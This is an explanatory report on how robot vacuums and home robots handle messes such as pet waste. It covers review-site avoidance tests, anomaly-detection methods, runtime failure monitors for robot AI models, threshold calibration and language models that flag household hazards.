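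*iRobot Roomba j7+ vs Roomba i1* shows the value of recognition most clearly. It compares the two robots under version 1.0. The j7+ has a camera and object recognition, while the i1 has only simpler light-based sensors. The j7+ avoided 93% of obstacles on the bare floor and 58% on carpet, and it never touched the fake waste. The i1 avoided no obstacles. These percentages look like totals over all three runs, since 93% is 14 out of 15 and 58% is 7 out of 12. If the other figures are also totals, the i1 needed seven interventions, and its six contacts with fake waste would account for all but one.

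RTINGS' results for other robots are more mixed:

| Robot | Always avoided the fake waste? | Other findings |
|---|---|---|
| Roomba j7+ | Yes | Much weaker on carpet than on bare floor |
| Roomba i1 | No | Avoided no obstacles |
| Dyson Spot+Scrub Ai | Yes | Skips floor near obstacles; gets caught on rug tassels |
| Dyson 360 Vis Nav | No | Poor avoidance in general |
| Dreame X50 Ultra | Yes | Copes with clutter more reliably than the Ecovacs T80 |
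| Dreame Aqua10 Ultra Roller | No | Moves around household obstacles more smoothly than the Spot+Scrub Ai |
| Ecovacs DEEBOT T80 OMNI | No | Good avoidance overall, weaker on carpet |

A newer robot is not necessarily safer. The j7+, from 2021, passed, but the T80, which RTINGS reviewed in June 2026, failed despite having a camera and lidar. In RTINGS' comparison, the Aqua10 Ultra Roller cleaned better than the Spot+Scrub Ai, but only the Aqua10 hit the waste. Reviewers and buyers mostly look at cleaning, so a manufacturer can do well without solving this problem.

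A pass is also limited evidence. Six successes can't rule out a failure rate of one in fifty, and the test uses only firm, fake waste of a standard shape. The fakes may also resemble iRobot's clay models more than a sick dog's mess on a rug.

### Twenty-four points at Vacuum Wars

Vacuum Wars, another review site, gives robots one point for each object they avoid in five tests. Four of the tests use simulated solid pet waste, toys, cloth and cords, and a final "torture test" combines them all (Vacuum Wars, 2025). The site's description of its method puts 24 objects in the torture test alone, but *The Best Robot Vacuums of 2026* (Vacuum Wars, 2026) gives 24 as the maximum for all the tests together.

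Roborock's Saros 10R, with software trained on 108 types of object, scored 24 out of 24 in 2025, the first robot to do so. The newer Saros 20 avoided only 17 of the 24 objects, which Vacuum Wars still calls above average. If a robot that hits seven objects is above average, most robots must hit many of the objects in this test. The total also doesn't show which objects a robot hit, which matters because running over waste could ruin a carpet, while running over socks would only be a nuisance.

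Vacuum Wars tests each robot on its most sensitive avoidance setting. An owner who chooses one of the Saros 10R's two lower settings to get more of the floor cleaned may see worse results. Despite the perfect score, the site advised people with busy households to tidy up before a run, because no avoidance system is flawless in a real home.

RTINGS, Vacuum Wars and Consumer Reports all buy the robots they test, and all may earn a commission when readers buy through their links. Consumer Reports, a nonprofit, uses the fees to fund its work. Commissions give a reviewer some reason to recommend a robot, perhaps an expensive one, instead of advising readers to keep their old vacuum. But the commissions probably don't explain the results on pet waste. RTINGS tells owners of accident-prone pets not to run the T80 while they are out, and that advice is unlikely to help sales.

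### What a longer list leaves out

Recognition is worth having because a firm pile of pet waste on an open floor is probably the most common serious accident. The difference between the j7+ and the i1 is large enough to matter in any home with a pet. The case for extending the list of things a robot can recognise is that each addition removes another kind of accident, and manufacturers can make additions through software updates, at least for robots that already have a suitable camera.

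But each entry needs the right response as well as a label. A robot should steer around waste, vacuum up cereal, mop up juice and keep away from mercury entirely. The Spot+Scrub Ai often steered around cereal, which is a harmless mistake, but treating something dangerous as dirt can cause harm.

A camera image isn't always enough to identify a substance. Water, urine and bleach can look identical on a white tile, and when they do, more training photographs would not help a robot tell them apart. A robot that correctly detects a clear puddle still doesn't know whether it should mop it up, and better spill detection could make things worse if it leads the robot to mop up bleach.

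The list of possible messes is also open-ended. iRobot's exclusions already include vomit, hairballs and soft waste, which are common in homes with pets. Paint, printer toner and broken thermometers are rarer, so a manufacturer has less reason to collect thousands of pictures of them. But together, the rare messes may make up a fair share of the accidents that remain once robots can avoid firm pet waste.

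When recognition fails, the robot often has no fallback. iRobot's promise covers avoiding the waste and replacing the robot afterwards, but not what the robot should do when it has waste on its wheels and more of the house to clean. Some hardware helps even when the robot doesn't recognise the mess. The Max 875, for instance, continuously rinses its mop roller with fresh water and scrapes off the dirt, which should reduce how much the mop spreads.

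A robot that has missed a pile is unlikely to detect the mistake later with its camera, because it uses the same software for the rest of the job and is even less likely to recognise the smear. It would need some other sign that something has gone wrong, such as a slipping wheel or a dirty lens.

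## How can a robot notice a mess it cannot recognise?

When a robot's wheel slips, software can detect that the run differs from earlier runs over the same tiles, even though the slip doesn't identify what is on the floor. This method, called anomaly detection, doesn't require any photographs of pet waste.

The makers first record many normal runs and fit a model to the sensor readings. On later runs, the software scores how far each reading differs from the model's prediction and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. The makers can also use normal runs to set the threshold, for example at the score that 99 out of 100 normal readings stay below. Mantegazza (2024), in the doctoral thesis *Hazard Detection for Robotic Applications as Visual Anomaly Detection*, likens the method to neophobia, an animal's avoidance of things because they are new. The method is practical because a manufacturer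 can easily record thousands of hours of ordinary cleaning.

### Signs a floor robot could use

Driving through something soft or wet could affect a robot's readings in at least five ways.

| Sign | What the mess might change | Status | Usual response today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brush-motor current | A clogged brush takes more power to turn | In products | Switch the brush off and back away |
| Wheel slip | A fouled tyre grips less | In products | Correct the position estimate or free the wheel |
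| Dirt-sensor counts | Lumps and grit strike the sensor | In products | Clean the spot again |
| Dirtiness of the mop water | The water at the dock turns dark or cloudy | In products | Wash the mop and mop the area again |
| Floor behind compared with floor ahead | The floor behind is the dirtier one | Proposal, though some makers say their robots recheck a stain | Clean the spot again |

None of these responses halts the robot, though the first comes closest. According to Vorwerk's *Why do the round brush and side brush on my robot vacuum*, a robot that catches a rug fringe detects the resistance, switches off its round brush and reverses so that the brush can spin free. Switching off the brush would also be right for pet waste, but reversing could drive the wheels through it again.

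The best evidence that waste makes wheels slip comes from cow barns. Rhijnsburger (2025) studied the Discovery Collector, a robot that the Dutch company Lely makes to clear manure from barn floors, in a Delft master's thesis, *The Applicability of Anomaly Detection Algorithms for Failure Prediction*. Manure often makes the robot's wheels slip and coats the ultrasonic sensors that measure the distance to the walls. A barn floor has far more manure on it than a kitchen floor has after one accident, so at home the wheels would probably slip less and might slip for only a few turns.

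The dirt sensor responds to hard particles. According to an early iRobot manual, *Roomba features, Roomba stops for 3 reasons*, it detects pepper, sand and rice but not pet hair or dust. It may therefore barely detect soft waste unless the waste has dried. Where the sensor detects enough particles, the iRobot app marks the place on its map with a dark green dot, so an owner might notice a trail of dots the next morning.

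Mop water is a more promising sign, because a mop that has been through waste will almost certainly dirty it. Narwal's *DirtSense™* (2024) explains that the company's Freo robot returns to wash its mops after every 12 square metres, and sensors check the washing water. If the water is dark, the robot cleans the same area again. Dreame's *Understanding Turbidity Detection in Your L40 Ultra* describes a similar check that leads to another wash and sometimes another round of mopping.

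Both checks come late, since the robot may have mopped 12 square metres and driven to the dock on dirty wheels before anything measures the water. The robot also can't tell a muddy hallway from a dog's accident by how dark the water is, and it responds to both by going back with a wet mop. Narwal considered monitoring dirt continuously during cleaning, but said in 2024 that the technology was not yet well developed and would be bulky and expensive.

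The patent *Robot cleaner and robot system having the same* describes a turbidity sensor, which measures cloudiness, in the robot's own water tank. But that tank supplies the mops, so the sensor would show whether the robot is putting dirty water on the floor, not what it has picked up. The sensor might be more useful on robots with a separate dirty-water tank, such as Dyson's Spot+Scrub Ai.

Of the five signs, only the comparison between the floor behind the robot and the floor ahead measures spreading directly. After an ordinary pass, the floor behind should be at least as clean as the floor ahead. If the floor behind is repeatedly dirtier, the robot is making things worse, whatever the substance is.

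Patents and products come close to this idea but don't fully implement it. *Cleaner*, a 1990s Minolta patent by Kawakami, Hamaguchi and colleagues, proposes shining near-infrared light on the floor and measuring how much comes back. Where the reading differs from a stored map of the clean floor, the machine scrubs carefully, returns to the starting point and measures again. If the spot is still dirty but scrubbing has made a difference, it scrubs once more. If scrubbing has made little difference, it stops scrubbing. The procedure has no separate branch for a floor that has become dirtier.

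*Dust detection method and apparatus for cleaning robot*, another patent, describes a robot that compares its camera's view with stored pictures of the floor after cleaning. If no stored picture is similar enough, the robot sets its cleaning power to maximum. This anomaly detector is reasonable for dust, but maximum power is about the worst response to a pile of soft waste.

Some robots on sale check a stain again after cleaning it, which is the closest they come to noticing a mess they cannot recognise. According to Dyson's *What is a robot vacuum cleaner?* (2026), the Spot+Scrub Ai checks the area after cleaning and repeats until the stain has gone, although RTINGS' *Dyson Spot+Scrub Ai Robot Vacuum Review* contradicts this. Homecrux reports that a Shark robot circles back under ultraviolet light for the same purpose. These checks begin only after the robot has detected a stain, so they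 would not catch a trail from a pile the robot missed.

### Reconstruction error

A single high reading often has a harmless cause. Brush current rises on carpet, for instance, so a fixed limit on it would either stop the robot on every rug or be too high to detect anything on tiles. An autoencoder addresses this by learning which readings usually occur together.

An autoencoder is a neural network trained to reproduce its input. The first half, the encoder, compresses the readings into a few numbers, and the second half, the decoder, rebuilds the readings from them. Those few numbers can't hold a full copy, so the network has to rely on regularities in the normal data, and its rebuilt readings become inaccurate when those regularities fail.

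Suppose a robot has two readings, brush current and wheel current. Both are 1 on tiles and 3 on thick carpet. An autoencoder that compresses them to a single number can use that number to represent carpet thickness and rebuild both readings from it. If wet waste clogs the brush on tiles, brush current rises to 3 while wheel current stays at 1. Each value is normal by itself, but the combination never occurred in training. The closest the network can get is 2 and 2, an average error of 1, compared with close to 0 on ordinary tiles or carpet. This *reconstruction error* is the anomaly score.

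The network rebuilds even normal readings badly if its middle layer is too small. If the layer is too large, the network rebuilds abnormal readings well too, so the error no longer separates them from normal ones. For pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, Mantegazza got the best separation with a middle layer of 16 numbers.

### The cumulative sum test

One odd score may still mean nothing, so a robot also needs a way to decide when several of them add up to a problem. Statisticians developed the cumulative sum test for this in the 1950s, originally for factory quality control. It keeps a running total:

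S_t = max(0, S_(t-1) + x_t - k)

Here x_t is the latest reading minus its normal average, and S_(t-1) is the total so far. Subtracting the allowance k each time keeps small fluctuations from building up, and the total never falls below zero. The alarm sounds when S_t exceeds a limit h.

Suppose k = 0.5 and h = 4, and the readings have been 0, which keeps the total at 0. Then a wheel picks up waste and the readings jump to 1.5. Each reading now adds 1.5 - 0.5 = 1 to the total. The total equals the limit at the fourth reading and exceeds it at the fifth, which sets off the alarm. With h = 8, the alarm would come at the ninth. If the robot takes one reading a second and moves at 0.3 metres a second, that four-second delay adds about 1.2 metres of smear.

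A higher h gives the owner fewer false alarms. Readings vary even when nothing is wrong. If they vary independently around 0 in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a standard approximation gives one false alarm about every 340 readings at h = 4 and about every 19,000 at h = 8. At one reading a second, that is about ten false alarms an hour at h = 4 and one every five hours of cleaning at h = 8. On those figures, a few more steps of delay seem acceptable unless the substance is mercury.

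Real readings are not independent, however. A rug can raise the brush current for ten readings in a row, which would set off the alarm at either limit. So it makes sense to combine the two detectors: the autoencoder allows for the type of floor, and the cumulative sum test adds up the remaining errors. The test also misses weak signals. If waste on a tyre raises the reading only to 0.4, which is below k, the total stays at zero however long the robot drives.

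### What a camera missed in the corridors

Mantegazza tested the autoencoder approach on camera images, some of them taken by a small wheeled robot in a university's corridors. The network trained on 25,844 frames of tidy, empty corridor, with no pictures of hazards. For the test, the researchers added things such as puddles, cables, unfamiliar mats, people and scattered screws.

The thesis reports results as AUC, the area under a curve that plots detections against false alarms. AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal frame scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. When the network processed the whole picture, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, the average AUC over the corridors and two drone settings was 0.82. In the corridors alone it was 0.74, with wide variation between hazards. The second column of figures comes from a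 version that processed patches, each covering a quarter of the picture.

| What the frames showed | Whole picture | Patches |
|---|---|---|
| Water on the floor | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| An unfamiliar mat | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| Screws and bolts | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Camera defects (dirty lens or extreme tilt) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mist (drone in a factory) | 0.95 | 0.25 |

The first row matters most for floor robots. A score of 0.63 for water is only a little better than guessing, which is easy to miss in the average of 0.82. The closer look helped a lot with water but made the network worse than guessing on mist. With still smaller patches, mist scored 0.10, meaning the network nearly always rated misty frames as more normal than clear ones. Mist blurs everything behind it, and the network can easily reproduce a small, smooth patch with little contrast. A thin film that dulls the pattern of a floor might go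 undetected for the same reason.

The result for camera defects is more encouraging. This kind of detector might flag waste splashed onto the lens, although the thesis groups dirty lenses with badly tilted cameras and gives no separate figure for either.

The researchers also let the detector stop a robot that they were steering around homes by remote control. When it detected something unfamiliar, such as a pillow, the software took over from the operator and stopped the robot at a safe distance every time. But the obstacles were ordinary household objects that stand up from the floor, which most robot vacuums can already avoid.

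Training on a few examples of hazards improved the results. On a later version of the corridor data, a different detector, which estimates how probable each image is, scored 0.73 after training on normal frames alone and 0.80 after training on known anomalies as well. An ordinary classifier given the same anomalies scored 0.73. Manufacturers that already have pictures of pet waste could therefore use them to train an anomaly detector as well as a recogniser, which would probably help somewhat with messes that are not in the pictures.

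### Watching how the robot moves

Other detectors monitor the robot's own behaviour instead of the floor. In *A Minimally Supervised Approach Based on Variational Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection* (2021), Azzalini, Bonali and Amigoni tested one on an assistance robot that searches a home for its elderly resident. The detector recorded the robot's heading, speed, acceleration and position once a second.

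Their network compresses everything recorded since the start of a run into a single point, and runs that have gone similarly so far end up close together. The software groups the points and treats a group as normal if it contains a run that a person has confirmed as normal. The training runs themselves need no labels and may include failures. Four confirmed runs were enough for the assistance robot, which could end up in any of four rooms.

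The detector raised the alarm an average of 3.3 seconds after something went wrong, and it wrongly flagged 0.7% of the seconds before that. An older detector based on reconstruction error took 6.8 seconds and wrongly flagged 20%, partly because its error also rises at some normal moments. Only 12 of the 238 runs were abnormal, so these averages are rough. Even a 0.7% rate would give a vacuum about 25 seconds of false alarms in an hour of cleaning.

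The problems in this test were getting stuck in furniture, leaving the usual path and moving too fast. A robot with waste on its wheels would still appear normal if it kept to its usual route and speed.

The Lely robot is a harder case because it slips and bumps into things in normal operation. Rhijnsburger tried to predict when it would get so lost that a farmer had to fetch it. The most useful step was to give the network the difference between expected and actual readings instead of the raw readings alone. On a small set of runs along one route, the F1 score was 0.44 with raw distances to the walls and 1.00 with the gap between each measured distance and the distance the map predicted. F1 combines the share of real failures that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect. A floor robot could likewise compare its brush current with the usual current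 at that spot on the map.

F1 fell to between 0.64 and 0.76 when the data came from six robots on several farms and the failures had many causes. The best version caught roughly 28 of 37 failures and raised false alarms on about 8 of 60 good runs. Rhijnsburger judged that it would raise too many false alarms for practical use, and real accidents in most homes are much rarer than failures were in this test.

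The detector averages its scores over five minutes, which smooths out brief bumps much as the cumulative sum test does. That suits a robot that gradually loses its way, but a vacuum moving at 0.3 metres a second covers up to 90 metres in that time, so a detector for spreading would have to be much faster. In the barn, a run counted as normal if the robot returned to its base without recovery manoeuvres, even if it had spread manure.

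### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Newer visual detectors often start from a large pretrained vision model instead of a small autoencoder. *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) describes one for robots that carry out a learned task. The vision model turns each image from the normal runs into a list of numbers, called features, which the robot stores. The robot then finds the stored features closest to those of its current view and reports an anomaly if the difference is too large. This method doesn't reconstruct images, so the mist problem should not arise in the same form, but a faint smear could still have nearly the same features as a clean floor.

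*Identifying the Unknown* (2026) uses a type of autoencoder to locate whatever doesn't belong in a familiar workspace, and a second model to describe it without a fixed list of categories. The system also worked with a camera moving around inside an aircraft fuselage, including from viewpoints that were missing from the training data. However, the training data has to cover the normal variation in the place, which is probably harder in a family's living room because it changes much more from week to week than a fuselage. Even in the fuselage, the researchers masked out whatever the camera could see through the windows and open doors.

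Many anomalies are harmless, and some recent work tries to sort them. In *Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), a language model receives a caption of the camera image and a summary of where the anomaly detector responded, then chooses whether to report a hazard, avoid a conflict such as a blocked path, or resume. This is close to what a robot vacuum needs, but the evidence so far is limited. In a manual driving test less than 6 metres long, the system detected two anomalies, and the number of sudden stops fell from 19 to 15. If the caption leaves out a puddle, the language model's only possible clue is the summary of the detector's response.

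### Harmless anomalies and changing homes

Mantegazza distinguishes anomalies from hazards for a similar reason. Screws on the floor can puncture an inflated tyre but don't matter to a drone. The thesis defines a hazard as a risk to the robot or its mission, and by that definition a pile of dog waste hardly counts, since the robot can drive through it and finish the job. For a household robot, the definition would have to include risks to the home. Anomaly detection can't identify those risks because it measures only how unusual something is, and a harmless Christmas tree is far more unusual than a damp patch by the dog's basket that the robot could spread.

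Homes also change. Families buy rugs and move sofas, the robot's brushes wear out, and the light is different in winter. A detector will raise more and more false alarms if its model of what is normal is never updated, but if it updates itself, it may learn to treat a mess as normal.

In the Minolta patent by Kawakami and colleagues, if careful scrubbing barely changes a mark, the machine stores the mark's reflectivity as the new standard for that spot. This makes sense for a scorch mark, which scrubbing can't remove. But if the mark is a smear that the machine can't lift, the machine also records it as clean floor and treats it as normal on later runs.

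Training on past runs carries the same risk. Jesse Newton's Roomba gave no sign of a fault on the night it spread waste through the house, so a system that learned from every run without a reported error would have learned from that one too. A single bad run among hundreds probably does little harm, but in a home with regular accidents, the robot could gradually learn to treat a slipping wheel as normal. The Milan method suggests an easy safeguard: the owner looks at the floor after one run and confirms that it went well. The owner would have to repeat this check after any big change, such as a new carpet.

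### When the readings are the same

Better algorithms can reduce all of these problems, but no algorithm can detect a mess that doesn't affect the robot's readings. A detector bases its decision only on those readings, so if a soiled run and a clean run produce the same ones, it must make the same decision about both. If the readings vary from run to run but have the same distribution in clean and soiled homes, a detector that catches 30% of the soiled runs will also raise false alarms on 30% of the clean ones. Its AUC will be 0.5 regardless of how much data it trained on.

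A weak signal limits detection in a similar way. Suppose urine on a smooth floor affects the readings in one soiled run out of ten and leaves no trace in the other nine. The percentage of soiled runs that a detector flags can then exceed the percentage of clean runs it flags by at most ten points. If it flags 1% of clean runs, it can flag at most 11% of soiled ones. A larger network or a better test might get closer to that limit but couldn't raise it.

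In many real accidents, the robot probably gets no sign of the mess. For example, a robot without a mop or a camera may drive through a thin film of urine without slipping, clogging or picking up any grit.

Adding another sensor can extend what a robot can detect. Dyson says its R3 Nurovi robot uses ultraviolet light to reveal stains that may be invisible under normal conditions, and Homecrux lists pet urine among the things Shark's lamp is meant to show. Kawakami and colleagues mention odour and moisture sensors as alternatives to their reflectivity sensor. An odour sensor would only have to detect that the house smells much worse than it did ten minutes earlier.

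Each of these sensors detects only some substances. Plain water has no smell and doesn't glow under an ultraviolet lamp, and mercury has no smell either. If none of a robot's sensors responds to what is on the floor, a person has to come and look.

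## Do robots run by general AI models notice when something is wrong?

A humanoid robot can examine a floor more closely than a vacuum can. The American company Figure says in *Introducing Helix 02* that its robots have cameras in the head and palms, touch sensors in the fingertips and sensors that track the position of the whole body. Such a robot could in principle bend down and hold a palm camera over a suspicious patch. But none of the listed sensors detects smell or moisture, so the robot could also miss a thin film of urine on a pale tile.

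Its software is different too. A *vision-language-action model* is an AI model that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. It learns from recorded examples of many tasks, so one model can be the basis for folding towels, making beds and tidying up. But the model outputs only movements, so a robot needs something more to tell its owner that a job is going badly.

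### What general-purpose home robots can do

In September 2026, Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to its chief executive, Brett Adcock (2026). The robots had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that they completed 56% of the trials, against 9% for a model that Figure had trained without its dataset of human behaviour. They succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, according to *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (凤凰网, 2026), an article on a Chinese news portal.

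Figure had trained the robots on these chores elsewhere, so only the homes and the objects were new. A tidying trial succeeded only if the robot put away all 13 to 15 toys, and any trial failed if a person intervened even once for safety, according to *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. These rules cover only the chore, so a robot that put away every toy but trod spilled juice into the rug would apparently pass.

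A few households already pay for robots like these. ABC News' *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026) reported in July that Tau Robotics, a San Francisco startup, offers cleaning by humanoids to selected applicants for $30 an hour. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* adds that the pilot is open to 1,000 households and that the robots vacuum, clean kitchen counters and take out the rubbish. *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (Maxam, 2026) reports that a person operates each robot from a central location, with help from AI. That person may notice if the robot pushes a vacuum through something nasty. Figure's trials, in which the AI failed 183 times out of 420, are better evidence of what the AI can do by itself.

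### What a monitor can measure

A *runtime monitor* is a program that watches a robot while it works and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. Researchers have built several for vision-language-action models and tested them mostly on robot arms that handle cups, plates, blocks and cloth.

These monitors rely on how the model controls the robot. The model takes in the latest camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and the instruction, and plans a short series of movements. The robot carries out the first few, and then the model makes a new plan from new images.

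**Distance from the training data.** Inside the model, each set of images becomes a long list of features, which the last layer converts into movements. A monitor can measure how far the current features lie from those the model produced on its training data. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, use the squared Mahalanobis distance:

D² = (f - μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f - μ)

Here f is the current list of features and μ is the average list in the training data. The covariance matrix, Σ, records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. Because the formula uses the inverse of Σ, a departure from the average counts for more when it breaks a usual pattern.

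Suppose two features each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they nearly always rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. If both are at 2, D² is about 4. If one is at 2 and the other at -2, D² is 80, although both points are the same straight-line distance from the average. The autoencoder in the earlier example detects the same kind of mismatch, having learned that brush current and wheel current rise together on carpet.

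VLA-FAIL calculates this distance separately for each movement in the plan and uses the largest, so one odd movement is enough to trigger an alarm. Many of these models start each plan from random noise, which would make the features vary even if the view stayed the same. To prevent this, the monitor uses the same noise for every measurement.

**Agreement between plans.** Each new plan overlaps with the unused end of the previous one. If the old plan had the hand moving left and the new one has it moving right, the model may be in a situation it can't handle. VLA-FAIL averages the gap between the two plans and divides it by the distance the hand covers in the overlap. An average gap of 1 cm scores 0.1 in a 10 cm reach but 0.5 in a 2 cm movement.

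A robot sometimes has a good reason to change its plan, so the monitor smooths the score. Each new total is 0.9 times the old total plus 0.1 times the latest gap. If the gap jumps from 0 to 0.5 and stays there, the total passes 0.25 only at the seventh new plan. Smoothing prevents many false alarms but delays real ones, much like raising the limit in the cumulative sum test.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes Sentinel, an earlier system that also checks whether successive plans agree. Each time the robot plans, Sentinel samples many possible plans and compares them with the previous set. A second part uses a model that processes images and text to judge whether the task is progressing. This could catch a robot that does nothing, which the first check would miss because the robot's plans would agree.

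A third kind of monitor is trained on both successful and failed runs. SAFE records the model's internal features at each step of these runs, then trains a small neural network, called a probe, to predict from those features whether a run will fail.

The labels for this training are crude because SAFE labels every step of a failed run as failing. If a robot picks up a carrot correctly and then misses the bowl, even the good grasp is labeled as failing. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) instead train their probe to give the worst moment of a failed run a higher score than the worst moment of a successful one, so the probe has to learn on its own when the failure happens.

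*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also learns from successes and failures, but it assesses what the robot is about to do as well. One part scores the current camera image for risk. Another predicts the image features that would follow from the robot's next movements and scores those. Either part can raise an alarm. For a robot about to put its foot or a mop into something, a warning before contact would be far more useful than one afterwards.

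### How well the monitors work

The table uses balanced accuracy where it is available. This is the average of the share of failed runs that set off an alarm and the share of successful runs that did not, so a monitor that always or never sounds an alarm scores 0.5.

| Monitor | What it checks | Examples it needs | Results on real robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel (plan check only) | Agreement between sets of sampled plans | Successful runs | Balanced accuracy of 0.55 to 0.72 on three tasks |
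| SAFE | Internal features, through a probe | Successes and failures | 0.68 to 0.89 on the same tasks |
| ReAP | Current image and predicted next image | Successes and failures | 0.71 to 0.90 on the same tasks |
| VLA-FAIL | Distance from training data, and agreement between plans | The model's training data and successful runs | Precision-recall area of 0.63 to 1.00 on six other tasks |
| SAFECAST | Same as SAFE, but with altered scenes in the data | Successes and failures, including some in altered scenes | F1 of 0.54 and 0.81 with two robot models, against 0.41 and 0.75 for SAFE |

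Liu and colleagues ran the comparison in the first three rows on a robot folding cloth, stacking plates and picking up cubes. They recorded the alarms but let the robot carry on, so the test measured detection but not the effect of stopping.

The precision-recall area combines, over all thresholds, the share of alarms that are correct and the share of failures the monitor catches. A perfect monitor scores 1. On the same six tasks, Sentinel's plan check scored from 0.18 to 0.98, so a method that works well on one task can be nearly useless on another. Combining methods doesn't always help. With one model on a kitchen task, VLA-FAIL's agreement check scored 0.99 alone and 0.74 after Seligmann and colleagues combined it with the distance measure. The combination was steadier across all tasks, however.

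Speed is less of a problem. VLA-FAIL added 1.3% to one model's planning time and 2.2% to another's. Sentinel's plan check is slower because it samples many plans. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the check took 224 milliseconds, while the robot's model took 67 milliseconds to make a single plan.

Problems are harder to detect on new tasks. Park and colleagues tested a Mahalanobis monitor in simulation and found a balanced accuracy of 0.67 on tasks from its training data but only 0.51 on others, barely better than guessing. This weakness matters more in a home than in a factory because a household robot is useful for the new jobs people can give it.

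### Conformal calibration

Each monitor produces a score and needs a threshold for raising an alarm. *Conformal calibration* sets this threshold from past runs so that the false-alarm rate has a known upper limit, if new runs resemble the old ones.

Suppose a robot has made 19 normal runs and its maker accepts false alarms on at most 10% of normal runs. The maker takes the highest score from each run and sorts these 19 scores from smallest to largest. The threshold's rank in that list is (19 + 1) × (1 - 0.1) = 18 (a fractional result would be rounded up). The alarm sounds whenever a score in a new run exceeds the 18th smallest.

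This works because the new run, if it is also normal and comes from the same conditions, is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in a combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top two places, and the chance of that is 2 in 20, or 10%. This is true regardless of how the scores are distributed or how good the monitor is.

A stricter limit requires more runs. At 1%, the same calculation with 19 runs gives 19.8, which rounds up to 20, but there are only 19 scores. The maker would need at least 99 normal runs, or over three months of nightly cleaning. If the robot runs every night, a 10% limit allows an average of about three false alarms a month, while a 1% limit allows three or four a year.

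The limit is also an average over many possible sets of calibration runs. If a home's 19 runs happen to be unusually smooth, its threshold will be too low. With 19 runs and a 10% limit, about one home in twelve would have a true false-alarm rate above 20%.

A monitor's scores often rise and fall during a normal run, for instance when a gripper touches something, so many monitors use a threshold that changes over time. Setting the threshold separately for each moment gives a long normal run many chances to cross it. When Liu and colleagues set thresholds this way for the image-scoring part of ReAP, balanced accuracy was 0.62, compared with 0.74 when they calibrated on whole runs.

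Using two alarms raises the false-alarm rate further. If each has a false-alarm limit of 15% and either can stop the robot, the combined limit is 30%. In one simulated test, ReAP caught 62 of 75 failures but raised false alarms on 21 of 75 good runs, or 28%, which is close to that limit. With a different robot model, it caught 51 of 60 failures and raised only 3 false alarms in 90 good runs. ReAP's calibration is approximate and doesn't strictly guarantee the limit, so its makers have to check the actual rate.

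Conformal calibration also does not limit missed detections. The calculation uses only normal runs, so a monitor that gives random scores can meet the 10% limit on false alarms and still miss about 90% of real accidents.

### When the home is different

The argument about ranks fails if the new run comes from different conditions than the first 19, and the 10% limit then no longer applies. For example, if the family buys a patterned rug after the 19 runs, normal runs may score higher and set off more false alarms, or all scores may fall, causing the robot to miss more accidents.

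In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to prepare for such changes. They added extra objects, cluttered backgrounds and reworded instructions, ran the robot again, and used these runs to train SAFE's probe and set its threshold. This improved results with both robot models on a real robot arm facing new objects, new tasks and different lighting.

However, an alarm that always sounded would have had an F1 of 0.73 with the first model, well above SAFECAST's 0.54, and 0.77 with the second, just below SAFECAST's 0.81. F1 doesn't count the good runs that a monitor correctly leaves alone, and roughly 60% of the runs in this test failed, so the constant alarm scores much better here than it would in a home. Still, these monitors clearly have trouble with unfamiliar scenes.

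A maker could instead calibrate the robot in the owner's home after delivery. This would account for the layout and furniture, but the owner would again have to confirm that the runs were normal. If the robot had spread a mess in two of the 19 runs and those runs had the highest scores, the 18th smallest score would come from one of them, and a similar accident might not set off the alarm.

### Asking a language model what is out of place

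People know that raw meat shouldn't be on the carpet without first seeing 19 normal runs. Large language models learn much of the same everyday knowledge from huge amounts of text, and a robot can use one to check a room.

*Don't forget to put the milk back!* (Mullen, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 1,000 scenes in VirtualHome, a simulator of household activities. Each scene used one of seven simulated homes and contained up to five hazards, such as spills, spoiled food, a lit candle or medicine within a child's reach. The simulator listed objects and their locations, such as medication on the living room floor. The language model GPT-4 then labeled each entry as normal, unsafe, unsanitary or unsafe for children.

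GPT-4 found 96% of the hazards. Its score fell to 90.5% after a deduction for reports that didn't suit the household, such as a warning about a knife on the counter in a home without children. The results depended heavily on the prompt. With just a list of objects, the method found 12% of the hazards. With locations and examples, it found 39%, and adding a request to sort entries into categories raised this to 94%. A robot that asks a language model whether anything is wrong may therefore get a much worse answer than one that asks it to classify everything in the room.

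These results assume perfect perception, a large assumption when the mess is unseen. In the simulator, a spill is an object named "spill", so the hardest part of the problem, recognizing the spill, is solved before the language model starts. Mullen and colleagues also sent a small wheeled robot into a real room 20 times, using software that built its list of objects from camera images. The detection rate fell to 82.7%. The software couldn't tell fresh produce from rotten and often failed to detect spills.

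*Hazards in Daily Life?* (Song, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) describes AnomalyGen, a system that both invents hazards and looks for them. Several copies of a language model take on roles such as homemaker or gardener and suggest dangerous situations, which the system turns into simulated rooms. Across 111 of these scenes, a language model identified the intended problem 76% of the time on the first attempt and 82% within three. The model again worked from a text description of each room rather than a camera image, and ordinary clutter was the main cause of its mistakes.

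In one of these mistakes, the model proposed throwing away a pill that was on the floor. The intended answer was to put it on a table. Song and colleagues consider the model's answer reasonable, and it may be for a stray pill, but an owner who needs the medicine would disagree.

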